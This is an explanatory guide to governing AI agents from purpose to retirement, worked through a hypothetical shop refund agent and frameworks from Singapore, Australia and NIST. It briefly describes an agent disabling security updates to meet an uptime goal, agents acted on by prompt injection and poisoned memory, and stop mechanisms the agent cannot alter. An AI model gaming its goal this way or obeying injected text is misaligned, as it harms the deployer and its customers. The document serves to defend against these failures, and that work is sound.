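# Governing AI agents from purpose definition to retirement

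## What AI agents are and the stages they pass through

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans over several steps and acts through tools to reach a goal. A tool is any function or service the agent can call to read or change something, such as a database query or a payment. While a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can look up the customer's order, compare it with the policy, send the money and tell the customer it is on its way.

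There is no consensus on how to define an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, notes that the law also had no clear definition at the end of 2025. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al.), a 2023 OpenAI white paper, sets no threshold and treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree that increases with the complexity of the goal and the environment, the system's ability to adapt to the unexpected, and the extent to which the system can reliably reach its goals with little human intervention or supervision.

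*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise definition. An agent receives a high-level goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, carries these out by calling tools or other agents, reviews the results, revises its plan and repeats until it is done. It also acts much more often than people check it. This last condition probably matters most for governance, because when people don't check each action, the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) depends on arrangements it made beforehand and on what it can find out afterwards.

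### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical shop's refund agent receives 2,000 requests a day. Of these, 1,800 are for $100 or less and average $30. Another 160 are for more than $100 and up to $500, and 40 are for more than $500.

The central part of the agent is its model, usually a large language model, which reads each customer's message and chooses what to do next. The shop gives the model instructions in ordinary language that set out the refund policy, the agent's role and what it must not do. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations, for example that the same customer claimed a broken lamp last month. Planning is the model's ability to break a goal into steps, which here are finding the order, checking the delivery date, judging the claim, and paying or declining. The agent's tools are the order database, the payment service and the email account. Protocols are the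 standard formats that agents use to exchange data with tools and with other agents. Agents connect to tools through protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic developed, and communicate with one another through protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent Protocol.

In May 2026, IMDA added controls and logging to its list of parts, neither of which does work for the customer. Controls restrain the agent by limiting what it can see or change, checking its inputs and actions with filters, and requiring human approval. Logging records what the agent did.

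Some agents start other agents to do part of their task. A refund agent might ask a sub-agent to inspect a customer's photograph, then wait for the result. IMDA describes three common arrangements: agents that work one after another, a supervising agent that calls on specialists, and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to each other. Agents with narrow roles can each have narrow permissions, which is an advantage over one agent that holds every tool. However, a deployer can no longer predict how the whole system will behave by testing each agent alone.

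The shop in the example has probably written only the instructions. The model, the platform and perhaps some of the tools come from suppliers, the companies that build or sell them. The shop therefore controls only part of what determines the agent's behaviour, and a supplier can change other parts even when the shop has changed nothing.

### Why governing an agent differs from governing a chatbot

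A chatbot's false statement causes harm when a person believes it, and people can often check it first. Syed and colleagues point out that once the same model has access to an account, the same error becomes an action that may be hard to reverse. At the shop, the requests for up to $100 alone total $54,000 a day. If the agent misreads one clause of the policy, it can repeat the mistake across hundreds of payments before anyone reads a complaint.

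Errors also compound within a single task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing catches them, it completes a twenty-step task without error about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. This calculation can overstate failures, since an agent that checks its results can notice and repair mistakes. It can also understate the harm, because it ignores the size of errors, and a small early error can grow. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which a model makes up one inventory figure and later steps order far too much or too little stock. If other agents or databases rely on the output, the error spreads through those systems too.

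Agents can also change after approval. A shop that approves an agent in March may find it behaving differently in June because the supplier has updated the model, a tool has changed or the agent's memory has filled up. Such a change in behaviour is usually called drift. Memory is a particularly awkward cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that reads a poisoned attachment, reasons over it, acts on it and remembers it, so the fault persists into later work, which could not happen in a system without memory. Some changes are deliberate. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) cites Claude Skills, reusable packages of procedure to which developers can add lessons from recurring failures, so that the agent's working methods improve over time, subject to review and testing. In either case, Syed and colleagues conclude that a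 single evaluation before launch soon goes out of date.

These differences can be overstated. IMDA calls the underlying risks familiar, since agents are software and inherit the weaknesses of both ordinary programs and language models. Six national cybersecurity agencies go further in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, advising organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. That seems right for much of the work, such as guarding passwords or keeping logs. It is less adequate for a system that chooses its own route to a goal, and the agencies concede that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents.

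### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space and autonomy determine most of what it can do wrong, and people often confuse the two. The action space is the full range of actions the agent is able and permitted to take. It depends on the agent's tools and the permissions attached to them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides when and how to act without human approval. It depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved.

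IMDA distinguishes autonomy from action space using variants of a software engineering agent. One variant may search and read any file to diagnose a fault, in any order and without approval, but it cannot write to files or reach any outside system. It has considerable autonomy but a small action space, and about the worst it can produce is a wrong diagnosis. Another variant may browse the web and modify files, which gives it a large action space, but it has little autonomy because it needs a person's approval at each step or must follow a fixed procedure.

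The first agent is safe as long as somebody has set its permissions correctly, whereas the second relies on the person who approves its steps to pay attention. That attention becomes harder to count on as the approvals mount up. Approving refunds this way has limits, because staff who examined all 2,000 requests closely enough to catch every error would be doing their old job again.

Agents can have intermediate levels of autonomy. At the lowest level of IMDA's scale, a person reviews and approves every action. At the next, the agent pauses at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it pauses only at failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the highest, it never pauses, and people at most audit its work afterwards. An agent's action space can also increase sharply. An agent that operates a computer by clicking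 and typing on the screen can do nearly anything a person could do at that computer, so people can tell little about its reach from a list of approved tools.

### The stages from purpose to retirement

An organisation makes decisions about an agent at different times, and each produces a written record that later decisions depend on. The table divides the agent's life into nine stages. Its records largely follow the documents that Syed and colleagues attach to the phases of their lifecycle. The last row comes from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency.

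| Stage | Question to answer | Main control | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does this task need an agent, and what must the agent never do? | A risk assessment that can end in a refusal | Purpose statement: what the agent is for, what it must not do, whom it affects, when to retire it |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the agent, and what do its suppliers answer for? | An owner: one named person, from approval to retirement | Register entry and a list of each party's duties |
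| Permissions | What can the agent reach, and where must it wait for a person? | Least privilege (only the access the current task needs, only while it needs it) and approval points (actions before which it must pause) | List of tools, permissions and credentials, the keys and passwords with which the agent proves its identity |
| Testing | Does the agent do the task, keep to policy and withstand attack? | Trials that include prompt injection: instructions hidden in material the agent reads | Test report and list of remaining risks |
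| Launch | Are the results good enough for real use, and for how much of it? | Launch gate (a decision against criteria written beforehand) and staged rollout | Signed decision and rollout plan |
| Monitoring | Does the agent still behave as it did at approval? | Logs, alerts and human review of samples | Action logs and review reports |
| Stopping | Can people halt the agent and undo what it did? | A stop mechanism outside the agent, which the agent cannot alter | Incident log |
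| Change | Does the earlier approval still cover the agent? | New tests and a new decision after any material change, meaning one too large for the old approval | Change record with versions and test results |
| Retirement | Does any part of the agent still run or hold access? | Removal of its processes, credentials, memory and connections | Closure record |

The controls in the table's first rows limit what the agent can do, and the firmest of them hold whatever the model decides. For example, the shop's payment service can reject any sum from the agent above a certain amount, whether the cause is a muddled plan, a persuasive customer or a prompt injection. But this limit does not stop wrong payments below that amount. A $30 refund to someone who kept the goods uses the same permission as a $30 refund to someone who sent them back. Somebody has to examine what the agent did to tell the two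 apart, and the controls from monitoring onward exist to detect and correct such errors.

Testing and launch come between design and regular operation. Tests show how the agent behaves, but only under conditions the deployer chose. In a staged rollout, the deployer gradually expands the agent's users, tasks or permissions, and can observe it under real conditions while it can still harm only a small number of people. At retirement, the deployer returns to the type of control used in the early stages and removes all the agent's permissions at once.

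Both types have drawbacks. An early limit prevents the agent from doing some useful work every day, while detection comes after at least some of the harm. How much the shop should rely on each depends largely on whether an action is reversible. The shop can pay a wrongly refused customer the next morning, but it will seldom recover money from a fraudster, so there is a stronger case for a firm limit on payments than on refusals.

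In practice, the stages also do not strictly follow the order of the table's rows. Monitoring, stopping and change continue together while the agent is live, and any of them can return the organisation to an earlier stage. Syed and colleagues return an agent that fails a gate to the preceding phase, and IMDA likewise expects an anomaly in live use to reopen the original risk assessment.

### The main guidance and its legal status

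None of the documents below is a statute. Legal duties come from laws such as the EU's AI Act or privacy law, although a contract can make voluntary guidance binding on the parties.

The older frameworks cover AI in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023. It covers all types of AI systems, and NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. NIST is now revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan had asked for a revision that removes references to misinformation and diversity, as slides from NIST (2026) show. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage their AI, and they can be certified against it.

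OpenAI's white paper of the same year is now mainly of historical interest. In it, Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices, including monitoring, limits on an agent's actions, and the ability to interrupt it. They divided these among the model developer, the system deployer and the user. They offered the practices as a basis for later agreement and listed open questions under each.

Guidance written specifically for agents came mostly in 2026. Singapore launched IMDA's framework on 22 January; version 1.5 followed on 20 May and an update on 5 June. The framework has four parts: limits on risk set in advance, human accountability, technical controls, and end-user responsibility. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch announcement, describes the framework as guidance and as a living document.

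The six cybersecurity agencies published their advice in May 2026. They are the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre, two American agencies (CISA and the NSA), and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their advice is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it is not binding. It covers security risks, which the agencies group into privilege, design, behaviour, structure and accountability.

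Australia also has guidance on agents for its own government departments, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 4 June 2026 as an addendum to its AI technical standard. The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* states that agencies that explore, develop or use agents "are expected to apply" it alongside the main standard, which makes its status a little stronger than that of the others. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) issued the main standard, it only encouraged agencies to begin applying it.

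The Singapore Consensus companion report on agentic risk management, from July 2026, is the work of researchers, companies and public bodies who met in Singapore that May. It has no legal force. Its ten principles fall into three stages:

- Design and development: least privilege, traceable identity (knowing which agent acted, and for whom) and auditability.
- Testing and deployment: validated deployment, resilience against attack, and stability where several agents interact.
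- Operation and monitoring: checks on behaviour while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, legible reasoning, and human oversight.

In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and is accepting comments on it until 18 December 2026.

### Which frameworks organisations have tried

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 have been in use the longest, but that record provides little evidence about agents. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) observes that both define objectives and processes but leave the implementation open. A shop could follow either one faithfully and still have to decide which tools its refund agent should have.

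IMDA's framework is closer to practice with agents. Its second version incorporates comments from more than 60 companies and adds case studies of real deployments. One comes from Dayos, an automation company that handed its internal IT requests to an agent after scoring each type of request for risk. Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year, but the account gives no error rate, and Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on. Cases like this show that a company can carry out the steps, but not how many failures the steps prevented. The Singapore Consensus companion report describes its own findings as exploratory. Large developers already use many of the practices it collects, but it describes the evidence behind the ten principles as very uneven.

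The academic lifecycle models are proposals. Syed and colleagues describe six phases, from specification to monitoring, with a gate after each. None of them covers retirement. They say that nobody has yet tested the model in production.

In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) propose five layers of control for hospitals, from a register of agents to their decommissioning. Having no data from real hospitals, they invented three, with 150, 400 and 800 beds, and simulated six months of operation 1,000 times for each under four levels of governance. In the simulation, their full model cut incidents by 56 to 63 percent compared with no governance. But they also assumed how often each level would detect a problem, with 78 to 92 percent for their own model and 25 to 50 percent for a simplified version of NIST's framework. These assumptions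 largely determined the ranking. The simulation is more informative about partial adoption. When the rollout of controls stalled midway, there were 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111, though this result also depends on rates they chose.

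## Defining the purpose and deciding whether to use an agent

Somebody has to write down what the agent is for before anyone chooses a model or connects a tool. Testers use this purpose statement to decide what to test, and reviewers use it later to see what behaviour the organisation agreed to. Writing it sometimes reveals that the task doesn't need an agent.

### Turning a goal into a purpose statement

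A goal that is clear enough for an employee can be dangerous when given to an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. Because security updates often require a restart, the agent might disable them, meeting its goal as written but leaving the system open to attack. This is usually called specification gaming.

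A usable version of the goal might read: "Keep the system available 99.9% of the time, not counting restarts for updates. Install each security update within three days. Never disable or postpone an update. If these requirements conflict, ask the engineer on duty." Not counting restarts removes the agent's reason to skip updates, and the ban covers any other reason it might find. The agencies recommend such explicit "do-not-do" rules. But no list of bans can cover every bad shortcut, so it is usually worth correcting the measure of success before adding another ban.

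The shop could easily make the same mistake. An agent told only to resolve refund requests quickly would do best by paying everyone, and one told only to keep refund costs down would do best by refusing. IMDA describes a conflict between two agents with roughly these goals, in which one offers refunds to close complaints and the other blocks refunds above a threshold. A single refund agent needs both goals, with a limit on each.

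The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* requires government departments to identify the tasks, goals, success criteria and business needs, and to determine which agentic behaviour the work calls for. A full purpose statement also covers permitted and forbidden outcomes, the people the agent affects, how much error is tolerable, the owner, a review date and the conditions for retiring the agent.

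Tolerable error is probably the hardest item to write. The error rate of the people who do the work now, measured on a sample of their past decisions, is a better starting point than zero. No refund desk achieves zero errors, and a team that cannot meet a limit soon stops taking it seriously. The statement should separate errors that are acceptable at a low rate, such as misjudging whether a lamp arrived broken, from errors that must never happen, such as paying a refund on an order that does not exist. The second kind should be errors that a fixed check can block, because a written ban alone will not prevent them all.

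The statement should include retirement conditions, even though retirement may be years away, because once staff rely on an agent, its owner will find reasons to postpone retiring it. Delay is also a security risk. The Australian Government warns in the same addendum that late decommissioning can leave an agent with lingering access and unintended activity.

### Agent, fixed program, person or nothing

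The organisation can also give the task to a fixed program, leave it with people or stop doing it. The six agencies note that an organisation may run less risk by cutting a low-value process than by automating it with an agent. If many of the shop's refund requests concern lamps that break in the post, better packaging would prevent those requests and spare customers the annoyance.

Fixed programs suit steps whose rules someone can write out in full. The Nextgov opinion article *Making agentic government work* (2025) recommends building rules-based automation first, because it is consistent, repeatable and explainable, and adding AI where the work needs flexibility. IMDA also accepts that fixed workflows serve some tasks better. For example, a fixed program can consistently check whether an order is less than 30 days old, but it would struggle to interpret a rambling message about a lamp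 that "sort of works".

The British innovation charity Nesta suggests mapping the task step by step, separating the mechanical parts from those that need expertise, and giving the mechanical parts to an agent. This advice is sound for work such as matching untidy product descriptions, which is repetitive but hard to reduce to rules. Where the rules are easy to write, an ordinary program is cheaper and easier to test. An agent's errors are easier to accept when the work would otherwise not be done. In Nesta's example, a nutritionist would have had to audit thousands of rows of product data, and realistically nobody would have done it.

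People should keep the decisions where mistakes are serious or the criteria are hard to write down, but an agent can still prepare the material. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract figures from tax returns and company reports and draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. Staff check the figures and make the decision, and the agents cannot start work on their own.

For the shop, a mixture of a fixed program, an agent and staff makes most sense. If a refund request takes a person five minutes, 2,000 requests take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. A fixed program can find the order and check the date and amount. The agent can read the message, look at the photograph and judge the claim. The 200 requests for more than $100 would take staff only about 17 hours, so staff can decide those themselves.

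### From risk factors to a tier

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). Five factors raise the impact:

- The domain: a payment tolerates less error than a summary of an internal meeting, and failure matters more when important processes depend on the agent.
- Sensitive data, particularly if the agent has a memory that carries personal details from one session to the next.
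- Access to external systems, to which the agent could leak data or send too many requests.
- The scope of its actions: whether it can only read or also write, and whether it has a few fixed tools or control of a whole computer.
- Reversibility: an agent can rebook a meeting, but it cannot unsend an email to a customer.

The likelihood of harm rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, and its exposure to outside content, since a web page or a stranger's message may carry a prompt injection. Access to external systems therefore matters both for what the agent can send out and for what can get in. IMDA's latest version adds two factors, the complexity of the system as a whole and reliance on an outside supplier whose product the deployer cannot fully inspect.

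IMDA's framework gives no weights or formula for the factors. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* notes that the framework also has no equivalent of the risk classes in the EU's AI Act, so each organisation has to turn the factors into tiers itself. How the Act classifies an agent is a separate legal question.

The automation company Dayos decided how much to use an agent for its internal IT requests by asking three questions about each type of request: how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. In the first tier, which holds 60% of tickets, the agent resolves requests such as password resets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. In the second tier, which holds 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining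 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments.

The method's main strength is that Dayos rated each kind of request separately. A single rating for the whole agent would have forced the company either to review password resets or to automate security changes. The method's idea of reversibility is more doubtful. An engineer can reset a password again in a minute, but if the first reset gave an impostor access, nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime.

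The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts agents into five levels of agency to decide how much scrutiny each gets before approval. Agents at the lower levels go through a light process, those in the middle undergo an established impact assessment, and those at the top go to an architecture review, with testing where appropriate.

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has a method that starts from what the system can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, lists thirteen capabilities, including code execution, official communication and business transactions. A developer identifies which of these the system has, looks up the risks listed for each in a central register, and scores every risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood. Risks that reach the organisation's thresholds on both scales need controls.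 In one invented example, 10 of a research agent's 38 risks reach the thresholds and need 17 controls. In another, 25 of a coding agent's 48 risks reach them.

A list of capabilities goes out of date more slowly than a list of tools, since several products may do the same thing and one product may do many. It is also more likely to reveal unexpected risks. But the gap between 10 and 25 is partly due to the researchers setting a lower likelihood threshold for the coding agent, so an organisation comparing its agents needs to use the same thresholds for all of them. The method also takes a lot of work. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* allows 6 to 12 months to adapt it to an organisation, and *ARCvisor* (2025) describes a tool for automating the assessments because manual ones are slow and error-prone. An organisation with one agent can reasonably start with IMDA's factors and use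 the capability list as a check.

Whichever method it uses, an organisation should be wary of average risk scores. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which shares only its abbreviation with GovTech's method, gives the example of a typical tool-using agent that averages 2.08 across all dimensions but scores 3 on two of them, the reach of its systems and the paths by which data can leave. Those two scores put it in the high-risk tier. This seems right, since a simple task doesn't make an agent safer if it can empty an account.

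The team that wants to launch an agent also has an incentive to keep its impact score low. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires the business owner to set the score and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it. Fixed reference points leave less room for argument. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one whose recommendations a person decides on scores 5, and one that writes directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10.

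### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Singapore sets no such limit and asks organisations to match their controls to the risk, then decide whether they can accept the remaining risk.

The case for the agencies' rule rests on the difficulty of measuring how likely an agent is to fail. A proportionate approach needs that estimate, but the agencies point out that current evaluation results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. A poor estimate makes the tier based on it unreliable. A simple restriction is also harder to get around by argument than a scoring sheet, and an organisation that starts with trivial tasks can learn from its mistakes while they do little harm.

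Singapore's approach has the advantage of taking into account what the agent does with sensitive material. Bank of Singapore's agents handle clients' tax records, which are highly sensitive, but they only write drafts. An agent that emails every customer of a garden centre handles no very sensitive data, yet could do more damage in an afternoon. A strict rule against agents using sensitive data would forbid the bank's agents and might allow the garden centre's. It would also leave out the risks of the existing process, in which tired staff make errors too.

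The two sides differ less in practice than their wording suggests. The agencies' document notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and it recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would hardly be needed if agents never took any. Its conclusion refers to "beginning with" low-risk tasks. In Singapore, the minister promised that government services would also start with low-risk transactions, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026). GovTech first limited its coding assistants to its own employees and low-risk systems, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* takes a middle position, stating that agents are often best used in tightly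 scoped internal workflows, with public servants making the final decisions.

Disagreement remains over whether to use agents for sensitive work under supervision. The law firm's summary of Singapore's cases includes Workday's recruiting agent, which helps to screen job candidates, a task that is hard to describe as low-risk no matter who makes the final choice.

Usage data show that most agents still do fairly safe work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and the data cover only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

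The 0.8% is also a share of calls, so agents that look things up many times before acting appear safer than they are. If the refund agent makes nine lookups for each payment, 90% of its calls are harmless, but every successful claim still ends in a payment that the shop can't easily recover.

Agents are increasingly used for more consequential actions. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Software tools made up 67% of them and 90% of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Most of these support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area with potentially high stakes. Downloads do not prove that anyone ran the tools, and the count excludes companies' private tools.

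Neither dataset contains failure rates by type of task, so neither can settle the dispute. The agencies' rule is the better default for an organisation that cannot reliably find its agent's errors or could not survive a serious one. The proportionate approach is more useful where an organisation can count errors and cap the loss from each, as it can with small refunds.

### The refund agent's statement and rating

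A strict reading of the agencies' advice would stop the shop from letting an agent make any payments. The shop still lets an agent make small payments, on the terms below. Here, a decision is wrong if a trained reviewer with the same evidence and refund policy would reverse it.

| Item | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Judge refund requests against the shop's published policy, 2,000 a day |
| Permitted outcomes | For up to $100: pay, decline with reasons, or pass to staff. For more than $100 and up to $500: recommend a decision to staff. For more than $500: pass to staff |
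| Forbidden outcomes | Paying without a matching order; paying more than the customer paid; paying to a different account; revealing another customer's data; declining without offering human review |
| People affected | Customers, including those who write poorly or in another language; refund staff |
| Measures of success | At least 90% of requests for up to $100 settled within an hour without staff, which is 1,620 a day |
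| Tolerable error | At most 1% of decisions on requests for up to $100, or 18 a day, with separate counts for wrong payments, wrong refusals and each language. No forbidden outcomes |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Review date | Three months after launch, then every six months |
| Retirement triggers | More than 1% wrong decisions for three months running; the supplier withdraws the model and no replacement passes the tests; a fixed program can do the work; no owner for 30 days |

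The measures have to be met together, because an agent that paid everyone would be quick but would break the error limit, and one that passed every awkward case to staff would miss the 90% target. Eighteen wrong payments of average size would cost $540 a day, or about $197,000 a year, which the shop has to weigh against the staff time the agent saves. A bad week is a reason to pause the agent, and the retirement triggers are for problems that pausing has not solved.

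The risk rating follows IMDA's factors.

| Factor | Assessment | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Payments; one error is small, but the agent can repeat it | Medium |
| Sensitive data | Names, addresses and order histories, kept in memory | Medium |
| External systems | Payment service and customer email | High |
| Scope of actions | Can write as well as read, through a few fixed tools | Medium |
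| Reversibility | The shop can correct a refusal but seldom recovers a payment | High |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure but judges claims itself | Medium |
| Task complexity | Few steps, but often disputed facts | Medium |
| Exposure to outside content | Reads messages from people who gain if it errs | High |
| Outside supplier | Model and platform that the shop can't fully inspect | Medium |
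| System complexity | One agent, with a possible sub-agent for photographs | Low |

Because three factors are rated high, the agent as a whole is high-risk before any limits are applied. The shop then rates each band of requests, as Dayos did, but it cannot copy Dayos's first tier, which requires full reversibility. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) rates the irreversibility of agent actions from 0 to 1. Reading scores 0.00, a database entry that can be rolled back 0.20, an email 0.80 and a completed payment 0.90. A refund is a payment whatever its size, so a $5 refund is about as hard to reverse as a $5,000 one.

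The shop rates the 1,800 small requests moderate and lets the agent decide them because it can afford to lose the money. The 160 requests for more than $100 and up to $500 could total $80,000 a day, so the shop rates them high and staff decide. The 40 largest fall outside the agent's task. The moderate rating holds only if errors stay scattered, so the shop also needs a limit on total payments to keep small losses from adding up to a large one.

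### The register of agents

An approved agent goes into a register, a central list of every agent in the organisation. Without one, organisations end up with what IMDA calls agent sprawl, where agents multiply without central management. IMDA recommends using a single system to issue and track all agent identities and their permissions, so the organisation can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs.

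A useful entry records the agent's unique identity, owner, current purpose statement, risk rating, status and next review date. It also lists the supplier, model version, tools, credentials, connected systems and any sub-agents. The refund agent is rated "high" even though most of its requests are moderate risk, because the same system also handles high-risk ones. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* similarly treats a capability of one agent as a capability of the whole system.

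Agents can go unregistered in several ordinary ways. An employee may install a personal assistant such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through chat applications and has permissive default settings. A team may leave a trial running after losing interest in it. An agent may start sub-agents that nobody registers. A supplier may also add agent features to software the company bought years ago, so the company gets an agent without having decided to use one. MSD limits the damage from such features by confining them to the supplier's own product unless it approves wider use.

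The six agencies recommend periodically comparing the register with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that is not on it. This works well for agents with their own credentials. An assistant that uses an employee's login looks like the employee, so the organisation also has to search expense claims for AI subscriptions, check installed software and ask employees what they use. Employees are more likely to answer honestly if registering a harmless agent takes ten minutes, which is a practical reason to keep the process light for the lowest tier.

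## Assigning responsibility and identifying legal duties

The register gives each agent one owner, but the refund agent's model, platform and payment service may come from three companies. If the agent pays the wrong person, each company can plausibly blame another. Syed and colleagues call it an accountability gap when an agent causes harm and nobody can identify who is liable. A deployer can close much of this gap by settling beforehand who does what among its suppliers and staff.

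### Which party controls what

IMDA now distinguishes platform providers, whose software runs agents, from system providers, which build particular agents. One organisation can hold several roles. The shop wrote its agent's instructions, so it is partly a system provider as well as the deployer.

| Party | Controls that only it can apply | In the refund agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to resist prompt injection; deciding when to change or withdraw a version | The shop can test the model but can't retrain it |
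| Agent or platform supplier | Recording what happens inside the platform; keeping customers' data apart | The shop sees only the records the platform exposes |
| Tool provider | Checking each call on its own servers and rejecting those outside set limits | The payment service can refuse any sum above $100 |
| Deployer | Choosing the purpose, tools, permissions and approval points; deciding whether to launch | The shop decides that staff handle the larger refunds |
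| User | Supplying facts and contesting results | A customer can object to a refusal; refund staff can report a pattern of errors |

Responsibilities are less clearly divided in practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. The platform can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

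Every party could use that conclusion to avoid responsibility. IMDA prevents this by holding the deploying organisation accountable for its agent's actions, however many suppliers contributed. This seems right, because only the deployer can decide not to use the agent. But being accountable does not give the deployer the controls it lacks, so it has to obtain them by contract or limit what the agent may do.

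### Who decides inside the deployer

IMDA suggests dividing the internal work among four groups. Senior leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Security teams set the minimum protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the policy, attend training and report faults.

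PwC Singapore divides responsibility in a similar way for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the purpose is legitimate and is accountable for responsible use. The technology risk team advises on access and controls. A development group called the AI Factory builds the system and watches for model changes. Staff check and approve each draft before they use it.

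The last of these safeguards works only when the output is a draft. Nobody checks a $30 refund before the refund agent pays it, so more of the responsibility falls on the owner and the people who approved the launch. The shop divides the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and risk rating | Owner (the head of customer service) | Owner, with the finance director's countersignature |
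| Launch or wider use | Product team, with the test results | Finance director, at the owner's request; the head of security can block it |
| Pause | Nobody | Any member of the refund, product or security teams, without asking first |
| Restart | Product team, with an explanation of the fault | Owner; also the head of security if an attack was possible |
| Retirement | Owner, with a plan for the work | Owner, or the finance director if the owner refuses or has left |

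Launching the agent requires more agreement than pausing it because a needless pause would cost less than a badly faulty agent could. If someone pauses the agent needlessly for a day, staff have to settle about 1,620 extra requests. At five minutes each, that takes 135 hours, which costs $5,400 even at $40 an hour. A badly faulty agent could pay out up to $54,000 on small requests in the same day. If only the owner could pause the agent, the shop would avoid a few needless pauses, but nobody could stop a faulty agent while the owner was asleep.

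Ownership can still fail in ordinary ways. If a committee owns the agent, each member may assume another is watching it. The owner may be a junior project manager who answers for the results but can't refuse a launch. Owners also change jobs, so the shop names a deputy and treats 30 days without an owner as a reason to retire the agent. The finance director has a conflict of interest because the agent saves money, and the security veto only partly corrects for it.

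### What suppliers disclose about safety

A deployer that wants to know how a supplier tested its agent will often find nothing published. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents (12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms) selected from 95 candidates. They recorded 45 items of information for each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

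Eight of the 45 items concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Business platforms were missing 66% of these entries, browser agents 60% and chat applications 44%. The missing information on business platforms matters for a shop, which would probably build its agent on one.

Other findings bear directly on a purchase:

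- For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information on testing by outsiders.
- Only four had a system card (a developer's published safety report) for the agent itself. Other developers documented at most the underlying model, which shows little about how the agent uses tools and memory.
- Twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four documented none, although they act autonomously, and some business platforms could only stop every agent at once.
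- Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally left that to their customers.

Public information was available on all eight safety items for Anthropic's Claude Code, but on only one item each for Manus and Moonshot AI.

The Index measures what companies publish, so it can miss careful tests that a company kept private. Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents themselves. Their sample also favours large, general-purpose products, excludes agents made for a single field and describes the market on 31 December 2025. The shop therefore can't use the Index to identify the safest supplier, but the Index does give it good reason to ask for test results privately, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and to write what it needs into the contract.

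### What to obtain by contract

IMDA advises deployers to agree with each outside party on security, performance and data protection, and to look for technical features such as narrowly limited keys and records of tool calls. Five terms matter most for the refund agent.

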